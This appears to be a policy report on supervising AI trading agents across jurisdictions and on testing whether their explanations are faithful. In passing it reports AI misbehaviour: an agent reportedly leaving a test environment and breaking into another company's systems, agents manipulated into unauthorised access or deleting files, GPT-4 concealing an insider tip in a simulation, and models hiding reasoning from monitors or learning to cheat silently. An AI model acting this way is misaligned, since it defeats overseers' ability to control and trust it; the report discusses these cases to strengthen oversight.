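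In November the OCC addressed part of the gap with a new framework that tells bank examiners how to assess generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls these "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people. The framework covers market activities, among other uses, and has components on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, accountability, and sorting agents into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) highlights human approval for consequential decisions, records that allow a bank to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm it has done.

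The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. But an examiner who follows it may ask for the record of a particular trade, and a bank that can't reconstruct why its agent bought the shares will have a problem even though it has broken no rule about AI. The framework also covers only the bank itself. If a national bank's own currency desk uses the agent, OCC examiners can ask about it, but the SEC and FINRA would question the broker in the takeover example.

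### The UK's named senior managers

UK regulators require financial firms to decide in advance who will answer for each part of the business. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally, but only if it proves that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The firm must also certify each year that certain less senior staff, including those who approve or monitor trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

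In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he hadn't made sure the bank had enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The case involved ordinary software, but a head of trading who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent is safe could face similar criticism. One fine, five years after the failure, is little evidence of how often the regime is used against individuals, and it was far smaller than the £48.65 million TSB paid.

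The House of Commons Treasury Committee argued in January 2026 that the regime isn't clear enough about AI. It criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI in their areas, but the FCA doesn't have to follow the committee's recommendations.

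The FCA says its existing rules already apply to AI and that it doesn't plan to add others. It has also begun a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of AI's long-term effect on retail financial services. That review will be of little use to a head of trading, and the existing rules still require her only to take "reasonable" steps. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84 per cent of firms said they had a person accountable for their AI framework, yet 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used. Some firms must therefore have a person accountable for AI that the firm doesn't fully understand.

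### The EU, Singapore and Hong Kong

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, the high-risk uses are assessing whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Trading, confirmation, settlement and reconciliation are not classed as high-risk, so the date when the high-risk duties start makes no difference to an agent that only buys shares for a bank. The Market Abuse Regulation still applies to that agent, as does RTS 6 when it trades algorithmically.

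The Act's high-risk list does include AI that monitors and evaluates employees. If a bank used AI to judge how carefully its analysts review trade tickets, that system could be high-risk even though the one that drafts the tickets is not. This is because the Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and rights. An AI trading system that is not high-risk under the Act is therefore not necessarily safe.

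In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA said that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement explains existing duties and doesn't create new ones.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) is more specific in its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, which makes senior management responsible for a licensed firm's use of them, including models from outside suppliers. The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk. For these, it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and the firm to test whether small changes in the prompt alter the answer. An agent that trades with the firm's own money isn't one of the circular's examples, but senior management's general duties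 still apply. The circular isn't legislation, but the SFC can count ignoring it against a firm when deciding whether the firm is fit to keep its licence.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on AI risk guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. The draft would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI. It would also require firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply stronger controls to those with greater potential impact. Singapore already has guidelines under which firms identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. In January 2026, its technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in all industries. The framework recommends that organisations limit what agents may do and give people meaningful responsibility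 for them.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules that reach the takeover trade | Guidance and proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Securities Exchange Act; SEC rules; FINRA Rule 3110 | FINRA's statements on agents; the OCC's framework for examiners |
| United Kingdom | Market Abuse Regulation as amended; Senior Managers and Certification Regime | The Treasury Committee's call for guidance to senior managers |
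| European Union | Market Abuse Regulation; RTS 6 | ESMA's statement on management responsibility |
| Hong Kong | Securities and Futures Ordinance | The SFC's circular on language models |
| Singapore | Securities and Futures Act | MAS's AI risk guidelines, in the November 2025 proposal; IMDA's framework |

All five jurisdictions have binding rules that can apply to trades involving AI agents, but none of those rules was written for agents. The texts that do address generative AI or agents are guidance or proposals. A regulator will therefore usually enforce an existing duty and use the newer texts to decide what a reasonable firm would have done.

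### What changed in the Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB's practices are voluntary, and the June draft says that following them doesn't release a firm from local law. They may still affect how supervisors read their own rules. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that the practices consolidate what major regulators already expect and are likely to influence supervision.

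The final text of 15 October puts more weight on higher-risk uses. CNA reports that the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical for these uses. The FSB strengthened this part partly because of feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in agents. CNA adds that policymakers had become more worried about AI systems that get around safeguards, particularly after an OpenAI agent left a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

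Under the final text, firms should also set risk-based triggers for human approval, and the takeover example shows why the choice of trigger matters. The June draft proposed triggers based on value for agents' financial transactions. If the firm had set such a trigger at $250,000, it would not have held a $200,000 purchase for approval. A $100,000 trigger would have held it, but the reviewer would have seen an ordinary order for a large company's shares. A trigger based on what the agent had read would have worked better. The firm could require approval whenever an agent trades in a company soon after reading an internal message about it, and show the reviewer that message.

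Someone also has to decide what sets off the trigger. If the agent must recognise that an email contains inside information, the control fails whenever the agent misjudges the email. Software outside the agent can compare its reading log with its orders and hold any order involving a company it has read about. This would hold many harmless orders too, since banks write often about large companies, so the firm would have to limit the check to certain senders or mailboxes. A case study in the final text gives another reason to keep such controls outside the agent. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

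The draft advised treating agents as "synthetic employees", but the final text says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as quoted by both PYMNTS and CNA. The employee comparison had some practical value, because an employee has her own login, limited permissions and a manager, and the draft also recommended individual identifiers and minimum permissions for agents. A bank like BNY can keep those controls regardless of what it calls its agents.

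Comparing an AI agent to an employee was misleading as a guide to accountability. A firm's rules on inside information rely partly on traders' fear of losing their careers, and that fear can't restrain an agent. A firm that treats an agent as an employee may also come to blame the agent for mistakes and regard its manager as merely unlucky. The draft already ruled this out in another passage, under which institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

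### Flexible principles or specific requirements

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, welcomed the FSB's efforts to promote a consistent and coordinated approach across countries in its response to the FSB's draft (GFMA, 2026). Without such an approach, a bank that works in 20 countries may need 20 versions of the same control. Countries can share flexible principles more easily than detailed rules, and principles are less likely to go out of date. The US agencies left generative AI out of their April guidance because it was changing so quickly. A rule that required human approval of every AI output would also treat an agent that fixes a $50 cash break like one that buys $50 million of bonds, and would use up reviewers' time on small corrections.

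The argument for specific requirements is that broad principles leave firms and supervisors unsure what counts as compliance. American Banker concludes that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. A senior manager who must take "reasonable steps" learns what they were only after something has gone wrong, when an investigator has the benefit of hindsight. Supervisors have a similar problem, because almost any control looks "proportionate" until it fails. The US Market Access Rule requires "appropriate" limits, and Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that couldn't block an order. RTS 6 is more specific. It requires an alert within five seconds, so compliance is easy to test.

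Specific rules can miss the danger as well. A regulator that wrote a rule on AI trading two years ago would probably have concentrated on order size and price, and the agent in the takeover example complied with every limit of that kind. Firms also tend to do exactly what a detailed rule says, so they can meet a requirement for human approval just by adding a button.

The case for flexibility is much stronger for approval thresholds than for basic controls. Regulators can't sensibly set one value above which every agent must ask for approval, because $100,000 is a trivial trade for a large bank and a serious one for a small broker. But they could reasonably require any firm whose agents can trade to have a named person who can change the agent's permissions, a log of what the agent read and did, and a recently tested way to stop it. These requirements don't depend on which model the firm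 uses, so they shouldn't go out of date quickly. An investigator would also need the named person and the log to apply any principle.

### Whether a named reviewer merely absorbs the blame

Suppose the broker responds to the takeover trade by having an analyst approve every order the agent proposes. She sees the company, the amount and a short explanation, and has a minute to review each order. When the agent next trades on inside information, her name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest person takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails.

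The best-known recent example is from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of drivers. The example only partly fits the objection, because the driver could see the road and had a brake. The analyst at the broker is in a weaker position because she can reject the order but can't see the email.

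Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that the promise of it makes faulty systems easier to adopt. On this view, naming a reviewer does harm, because it lets a firm deploy an agent that it couldn't justify leaving unsupervised. Green wants organisations to show that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it. A trading firm could do this by, for example, seeding errors into its review queue.

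Defenders of named responsibility reply that without it nobody has a reason to limit the system. Suppose that letting the agent search more mailboxes would add $300,000 a year to the desk's profit but create a 3 per cent annual chance of a breach that costs the firm $20 million. The expected cost is $600,000 a year, so the firm should refuse. The head of the desk receives 10 per cent of its profit as a bonus, so she gains $30,000 a year by allowing the access if a breach costs her nothing. She has a reason to refuse if a breach would cost her $1.5 million in deferred pay and future earnings, because her expected loss is then $45,000 a year.

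If the firm makes the analyst responsible instead, she faces the same expected loss of $45,000 but doesn't control access to the mailboxes. The head of the desk still gains $30,000 by granting access, and so grants it. Making the analyst responsible changes who bears the loss from a breach but doesn't make a breach less likely. The objection and the reply are therefore both right, but about different people. Responsibility gives a useful incentive to someone who can change the agent's permissions, slow it down or switch it off, but not to someone who can only approve its output.

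FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires the principal whom a broker designates for a type of business to have the authority to supervise it. The UK regime also tends to place responsibility with people who have authority, because it starts with senior managers. A firm can still separate the two in practice by delegating the agent's daily supervision to junior staff and leaving decisions about its data and limits to the people who earn from it. An investigator could test for this by asking whether the named person has ever refused to widen the agent's access, and what happened to her afterwards.

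Reviewers can still be responsible for their own conduct. If an analyst has the source documents, enough time and the power to hold an order, but approves it without looking at it, she has done her job badly. The firm should be accountable for how the review was set up if she lacks any of the three.

Heavy personal penalties can also lead managers to refuse changes that would benefit the firm. If better barriers cut the chance of a breach to 1 per cent, the wider access would bring the firm $300,000 a year at an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm should accept it. A head of desk who stood to lose $5 million would still refuse, because her expected loss of $50,000 would exceed her $30,000 bonus. Good candidates might also avoid a job that makes them answer for systems nobody fully understands. Evidence on how strongly personal responsibility changes behaviour is limited. When the PRA evaluated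 the UK regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved conduct, but they were describing their own behaviour to their supervisor.

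## What an explanation must show before AI makes trading decisions

A bank's pricing model suggests a spread of 10 basis points on a $10 million bond trade, instead of its usual 2. The spread is the gap between the prices at which the bank buys and sells. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, or $1,000 on this trade. The trader has perhaps half a minute to accept the suggestion or change it. She needs to know which inputs raised the spread and whether any of them are wrong. For example, the model's inventory figure might still include bonds she sold ten minutes ago.

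The risk manager who sets the model's limits has more time, and wants to know how the model will behave over thousands of quotes, including in market conditions it hasn't yet encountered. A supervisor may ask months later whether the bank placed orders to mislead other traders. She needs evidence, beyond the bank's own account, of what data the system had when it placed or cancelled each order.

In its June draft, the FSB calls an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of a model's general behaviour "global". The trader needs a local explanation and the risk manager needs a global one, while the supervisor may need both. An explanation that is good enough for one of them can therefore be useless to another. The draft also says that firms need explainability to hold people accountable, to judge whether a model is sound and to comply with the law, rather than as an end in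 itself.

### What each method can establish

Some models need no separate explanation. If a bank calculates its spread with a short formula, the trader can check the answer herself. But *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with 500 branches is readable in principle but not in half a minute. The paper, from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives its authors' own views. For models too complex to read, it describes methods that analyse an output after the model has produced it.

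| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much of an output to credit to each input, compared with a chosen starting point | What happens if one input changes |
| Counterfactual | That a particular change would have altered the output | Whether other changes would have done so too |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote about its decision | That the decision came from this reasoning |
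| Log of an agent's steps | What the agent opened, which tools it used and what it ordered | How much weight it gave to each item |

SHAP and LIME are two common feature attribution methods. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs, while LIME changes the inputs slightly, reruns the model many times and fits a simpler model to the results. Traders often want a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with inventory below $40 million, the spread would have been 5 basis points". But which change is smallest depends on how the software compares a $10 million change in inventory with a one-point change in volatility, and the firm has to choose that scale.

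A language model can also write out its reasoning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such text may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer. They mention research in which Anthropic partly traced the steps inside one of its models, but a bank that rents a model usually can't inspect its internal workings.

Logs are more useful for ruling out causes of a trade than for proving them. If a complete log shows that an agent never opened an email about a takeover, the email can't explain why the agent bought the company's shares. If the agent did open the email, the log alone doesn't show whether it would have bought the shares anyway.

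### What a Shapley attribution leaves out

SHAP uses a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Two inputs to the bank's pricing model can illustrate the method. The last column shows a second, invented model for comparison.

| Volatility | Inventory | Spread in the bank's model | Spread in a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2 | 2 |
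| High | Normal | 5 | 7 |
| Normal | High | 3 | 5 |
| High | High | 10 | 10 |

The method starts from the normal spread of 2, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. In the bank's model, high volatility adds 3 basis points if it comes first (from 2 to 5) and 7 if it comes second (from 3 to 10). High inventory adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. The credits are therefore

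volatility: (3 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5

inventory: (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3

The two figures add up to 8 basis points, exactly the difference between the quoted spread and the normal one. Selling the excess inventory would cut the spread from 10 basis points to 5, but a trader could reasonably read the figures as separate charges and expect a cut of only 3. On a $10 million trade, the spread would narrow by $5,000 instead of the $3,000 she expected.

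The attribution doesn't show that the two inputs reinforce each other. High volatility alone adds 3 basis points and high inventory alone adds 1, so the other 4 appear only when both are high. The Shapley method splits those 4 equally between the two inputs.

The second model produces the same attribution, 5 for volatility and 3 for inventory, but there the two effects add up. High inventory always adds 3 basis points in this model, while in the bank's model it adds 1 in a calm market and 5 in a volatile one. A risk manager setting an inventory limit needs to know which model he has, and he couldn't tell from the attributions alone.

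The explanation also depends on the starting point. If the market has been volatile for a month and the bank treats high volatility as normal, the method attributes 5 basis points to inventory and none to volatility, even though the quote is the same.

The bank can report the combined effect separately, as 3 for volatility, 1 for inventory and 4 for the two together. This is easy with two inputs, but with 30 there are 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations, so software usually estimates the attributions, and the bank has to decide which combinations to examine. The attributions do not show whether 10 basis points is a good price.

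### Reconstructing a decision from records

Five tests can show whether an explanation is good enough to rely on. One, whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision from records, closely resembles a published proposal. The other four are inferences from weaknesses that regulators and researchers have described.

In *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices*, Devin (2026), an independent practitioner, proposes that firms be able to show why they relied on an AI output in each important decision. Firms would check the output by means independent of the system before relying on it, and keep enough evidence to reconstruct the decision. They would also back up an agent's written reasoning with other evidence. This is one person's suggestion, but under the OCC's framework, examiners also look for records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions.

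To run the test, a firm could pick 100 past trades and give only the stored records to someone from another team, who then tries to work out what the system saw, which model version and instructions it used, what it did at each step and which limits applied. The records have to show the data as they stood at the time, because if a supplier has since corrected a wrong price, the corrected file can make a reasonable trade look foolish. Devin's standard is whether the firm was justified in relying on the output at the time, not whether the trade made money.

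Rerunning a language model on the same records may not produce the same trade, because its output is partly random. Suppose the agent bought a share, and in 20 reruns it buys 17 times and does nothing three times. The log still proves that the purchase happened, but an explanation that presents it as inevitable is wrong. Suppliers also retire old models, so a firm that stores only the inputs may be unable to rerun the decision later. Devin doesn't ask firms to reproduce a model's internal calculations.

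A pricing system that makes 50,000 quotes a day would produce too many records for anyone to examine individually. In such cases, Devin accepts evidence about the controls as a whole, as long as the firm can reconstruct samples and any quote someone challenges. He wants deeper sampling where volume is high or many decisions depend on the same system, because small decisions can add up to a large risk.

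Reconstructing an agent's decision can't establish that its stated reason was the real one, because a bank could keep an excellent record of a false explanation. Xia and colleagues, in their review of trading agents, treat faithful explanations as something designers still have to secure by keeping structured records of what an agent observes and decides.

### Changing a factor that the explanation cites

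Suppose an AI agent sells a share and writes that it did so because of a profit warning. The firm can test this explanation by removing the warning from the agent's inputs and rerunning the agent. If the explanation is faithful, the agent should sell less often. The firm should also change something the agent didn't mention, such as a message from a colleague, and the decision should stay roughly the same.

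Because the output varies between runs, the firm has to compare how often the agent sells with and without the warning. If the agent sells in 45 of 50 runs with the warning and 44 of 50 without it, the warning explains very little. If the agent sells in only 10 of the 50 runs without the warning, the explanation is well supported.

This test is an inference from the warning by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that an explanation may not represent the model's actual decision. No regulator's text discussed here prescribes it. The FSB recommends sensitivity testing, but to find out when a model's outputs become unreliable, not to check its explanations.

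A true explanation can fail when the firm tests it by removing the stated reason and checking whether the decision changes. If a company has issued a profit warning and the agent's holding of its shares exceeds the position limit, either fact may be enough to make the agent sell. In that case, removing only the warning changes nothing, even though it was a real reason, so the firm has to remove both facts and then restore them one at a time. The changes to the inputs also have to be realistic. If the firm sets volatility to normal but leaves trading volume at crisis levels, it is testing the model on a market that may never exist.

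Experiments on language models have used the same idea. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

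A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing about it, because there is nothing to work out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task required them to reason in writing. An agent that has to work through a complicated hedge may therefore reveal more than one that reacts to a single tip. Both studies tested models that suppliers have since replaced, so their percentages don't apply to a current trading agent. The findings still give a bank good reason to run the test on its own agent before trusting its explanations.

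### Comparing the reasons for similar cases

If two clients ask for the same bond in the same size within a minute, they should normally get similar quotes for similar reasons. If one client's wider spread is attributed to volatility and the other's to inventory, at least one of those explanations is probably wrong.

This test is also inferred. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability as a known weakness of explanation methods, because small changes in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. The FSB wants firms to check whether the same question gets the same answer at different times, and warns that small changes in wording can significantly alter a language model's output. Both points suggest that firms should compare the model's reasons as well as its answers.

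A firm can take 500 real price requests and edit a copy of each in a way that shouldn't affect the price. It might write "10mm" as "10,000,000" or replace the client's name with that of another client in the same pricing tier. It then counts how often the quote or the main reason given for it changes. If changing the name makes a difference, the model may be using something about the client that the explanation doesn't mention.

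In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this kind of inconsistency in 13 per cent of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

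Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well here but poorly in the hint experiment, which suggests that consistent reasons may be incomplete. For example, a model that gave "market conditions" as its reason for every decision would be consistent without explaining why it made any of them.

Similar cases can also get different decisions for a good reason. If the bank widens its spreads once inventory passes $50 million, requests that arrive when inventory is $49.9 million and $50.1 million should get different quotes. A good explanation would include the threshold, which an attribution listing only "inventory" would omit.

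### Measuring whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still make a reviewer less careful. The FSB says information about AI should support "effective challenge", but in its draft it doesn't ask firms to measure whether explanations help reviewers catch bad decisions. The need for that test is an inference from experiments, in several of which explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

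Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same with 308 people who read a language model's answers to factual questions. In the loan experiment from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, participants relied too much on the AI whether they got explanations through a dashboard or a chat, and even more when a language model wrote the chat.

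Other results are more encouraging. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

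The difference seems to be whether the explanation lets the reviewer check something. A trader can agree with a paragraph about market stress but can't check it, whereas "Inventory: $62 million at 10.42", with a link to the position record, lets her see that the figure is out of date. The participants in these experiments weren't professional traders, who know more about the subject but have less time, so a bank would have to test this on its own desk.

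A firm could give one group of traders the model's proposals with explanations and another group the same proposals without them. In a hypothetical test, each group reviews 400 proposals, 40 of them bad.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals caught | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Good proposals wrongly rejected | 18 of 360 | 7 of 360 |
| Correct decisions | 91.5% | 93.3% |

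The explanations improve overall accuracy, but four more bad trades go through. If a bad trade costs $50,000 on average and a wrongly rejected good one costs $2,000, the four extra bad trades cost $200,000, while the 11 fewer wrong rejections save $22,000. A bank that measured only accuracy would introduce the explanations despite the net loss of $178,000.

With so few bad proposals, the difference between 24 and 20 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent, the bank would need about 150 bad proposals in each group. That is feasible for quotes but hard for a desk that makes a few large investments a month.

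### Predicting when the system would leave its mandate

A limit sets how much an agent may trade, while a mandate also specifies the purpose of the trading. Suppose a bank lets an agent sell up to $50 million of Treasury futures to protect the desk against a fall in the value of its bonds. The agent explains that it sells futures in proportion to the bonds the desk holds. The desk then agrees to buy $20 million of bonds from a client, the agent sells futures to match, and the client cancels.

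If the explanation is right, the agent should buy the futures back. If it keeps them because it expects prices to fall, it is betting on prices rather than hedging. The limit doesn't prevent this, because the position is still well below $50 million.

The risk manager can test the explanation by using it to write down predictions of what the agent will do in a set of difficult cases, and then running the agent on those cases in a simulation. The cases might include a halt in the futures market, missing inventory data or a loss near the end of the quarter. The more often the predictions are wrong, the less the explanation shows about where the agent's mandate would fail.

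The need for this test is inferred from the FSB's final text, which, as PYMNTS quotes it, warns that agents may act "outside intended boundaries". The approval triggers that CNA reports also work only if firms know which situations are likely to make an agent exceed those boundaries. International insurance supervisors have gone a little further. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, they want insurers to ensure that an AI system fails safely or hands over to a person when unexpected conditions make it unreliable.

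Evidence is mixed on whether an agent's own account will reveal a breach. One hint in Chen and colleagues' experiment stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used this hint, Claude mentioned it in 41 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 19 per cent. In Apollo Research's insider-trading simulation, GPT-4 usually mentioned the tip only in its private reasoning.

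Firms should therefore investigate when an agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but should not take innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the agent is behaving properly. They should also be careful about training agents to write acceptable reasons. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it.

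If an agent stays within its mandate in all of 300 simulated cases, its true failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as 1 per cent. The simulation is even weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

### Controls for models that a firm can't explain

Many models will fail at least one of these tests. The FSB's June draft lists compensating controls, which are safeguards that make limited explainability more acceptable. They could apply to the bond-pricing model as follows.

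| Control in the FSB's draft | Example for the pricing model |
|---|---|
| Stricter limits on use | It quotes only frequently traded bonds, up to $1 million |
| A second model for comparison | A simple formula also produces a quote, and a trader looks at differences above 3 basis points |
| Sensitivity and stress testing | Staff raise volatility and inventory together and record the spread |
| Stronger data governance | Software stops the model if its inventory data are more than a minute old |
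| More validation and testing | An independent team tries it on bonds and periods that the developers didn't use |
| More human oversight | A trader examines a sample of quotes after they go out |

Stress testing would have found the effect that the Shapley attribution left out, without anyone examining the model's internal workings. More human oversight is a weaker remedy, because the reviewer has to judge outputs that the firm has admitted it can't explain. The reviewer can judge them better by comparing them with something else, such as the formula's quote. The FSB says comparisons help most when the other model uses different data or a different method.

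If controls can't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the draft says the firm should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if that model performs worse. DIGIT's summary of the final text is milder. It says firms favour explainable models "where appropriate" and add controls where transparency is limited.

The choice between the two kinds of model often depends on the probability of a rare, large loss, which the firm doesn't know. Suppose the complex model would earn $400,000 a year more than the formula but might cause a rare $10 million loss. It is worth using if the yearly chance of that loss is 2 per cent, which costs $200,000 a year on average, but not if it is 5 per cent, which costs $500,000. A firm that can't explain the model will find it hard to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. This is the best argument for the simpler model, and it is much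 stronger when a mistake could cause a large loss than when a limit caps the loss at $50,000.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are somewhat more permissive. They suggest that regulators could waive explainability standards for a model that is "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones, as long as it falls only slightly short of those standards. The firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and install circuit breakers that stop it in extreme conditions. For calculating how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing such models only for certain risks, or setting a minimum for the result.

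A trading agent built on a rented language model would be unlikely to qualify for this waiver. Nobody at the bank knows how the supplier trained the model, so the gap in explainability isn't small, and investment results usually take too long to show that it is unambiguously better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that poor explainability may restrict language models to low-risk activities. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. Its standards bar a firm from considering a supplier's model fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, which, read literally, would exclude every rented language model.

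Supervisors also need a way to check what firms tell them. Project Noor aims to build a prototype for this, led by the BIS Innovation Hub's centre in Hong Kong with the authorities of Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. According to the FSB's June draft, the prototype would show supervisors in plain language and pictures which factors influenced a model's decision and how sensitive the decision was to changes in them. Checking that sensitivity resembles the test of changing a cited factor. The draft gives no results, so it is too early to say whether the tools could handle an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The plain-language summaries would also need testing, since they can be as unfaithful as the model's own explanation.

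### Whether outcome tests and hard limits are enough

Some practitioners would skip most of this, because human traders can't fully explain their decisions either, and banks manage them with limits and profit-and-loss records. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. If a trader's reasons may be invented too, it seems unfair to require more of software.

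The comparison is a good argument against relying on a model's written reasons, but a weaker one against requiring explanations at all, because regulators don't rely on a trader's own account either. When they suspect manipulation, they read her messages and compare them with her orders. The equivalent for an agent is a complete log. A bank can also change one fact and have the agent make the same decision again 50 times, which it can't do with a trader.

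Traders also differ from each other, so if one misjudges volatile markets, her colleagues may not. A bank that uses one model on 20 desks has the same flaws on all 20, so an undetected flaw does more damage.

Outcome testing works well for a program that splits orders, because the program produces thousands of small results a day. If it also has hard limits and a log, it needs little further explanation. But results for rare conditions accumulate slowly, even in a busy system. If volatility and inventory are both high on only two of about 250 trading days a year, the bank will see the 10-basis-point spread on only those two days, and the annual average will hardly show it. Running the model four times before the first quote would have revealed it.

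For slower decisions, the bank often has only a backtest to rely on, and many published backtests don't report basic precautions. A profitable trade can still be unlawful. The FSB says more generally that firms need to consider whether an AI agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because all the tests described here except reconstruction are a kind of outcome test. They measure what the model or its reviewers do when something changes, and they don't require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. A bank can also choose among them. If no person reviews the trades, it needn't test whether explanations help reviewers. If nobody relies on the agent's written reasons, it can remove them from the screen and work on logs and simulated cases instead. An agent that makes a few large trades a month for reasons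 it writes itself needs much more testing, because the bank may not be able to judge it by its results for years.
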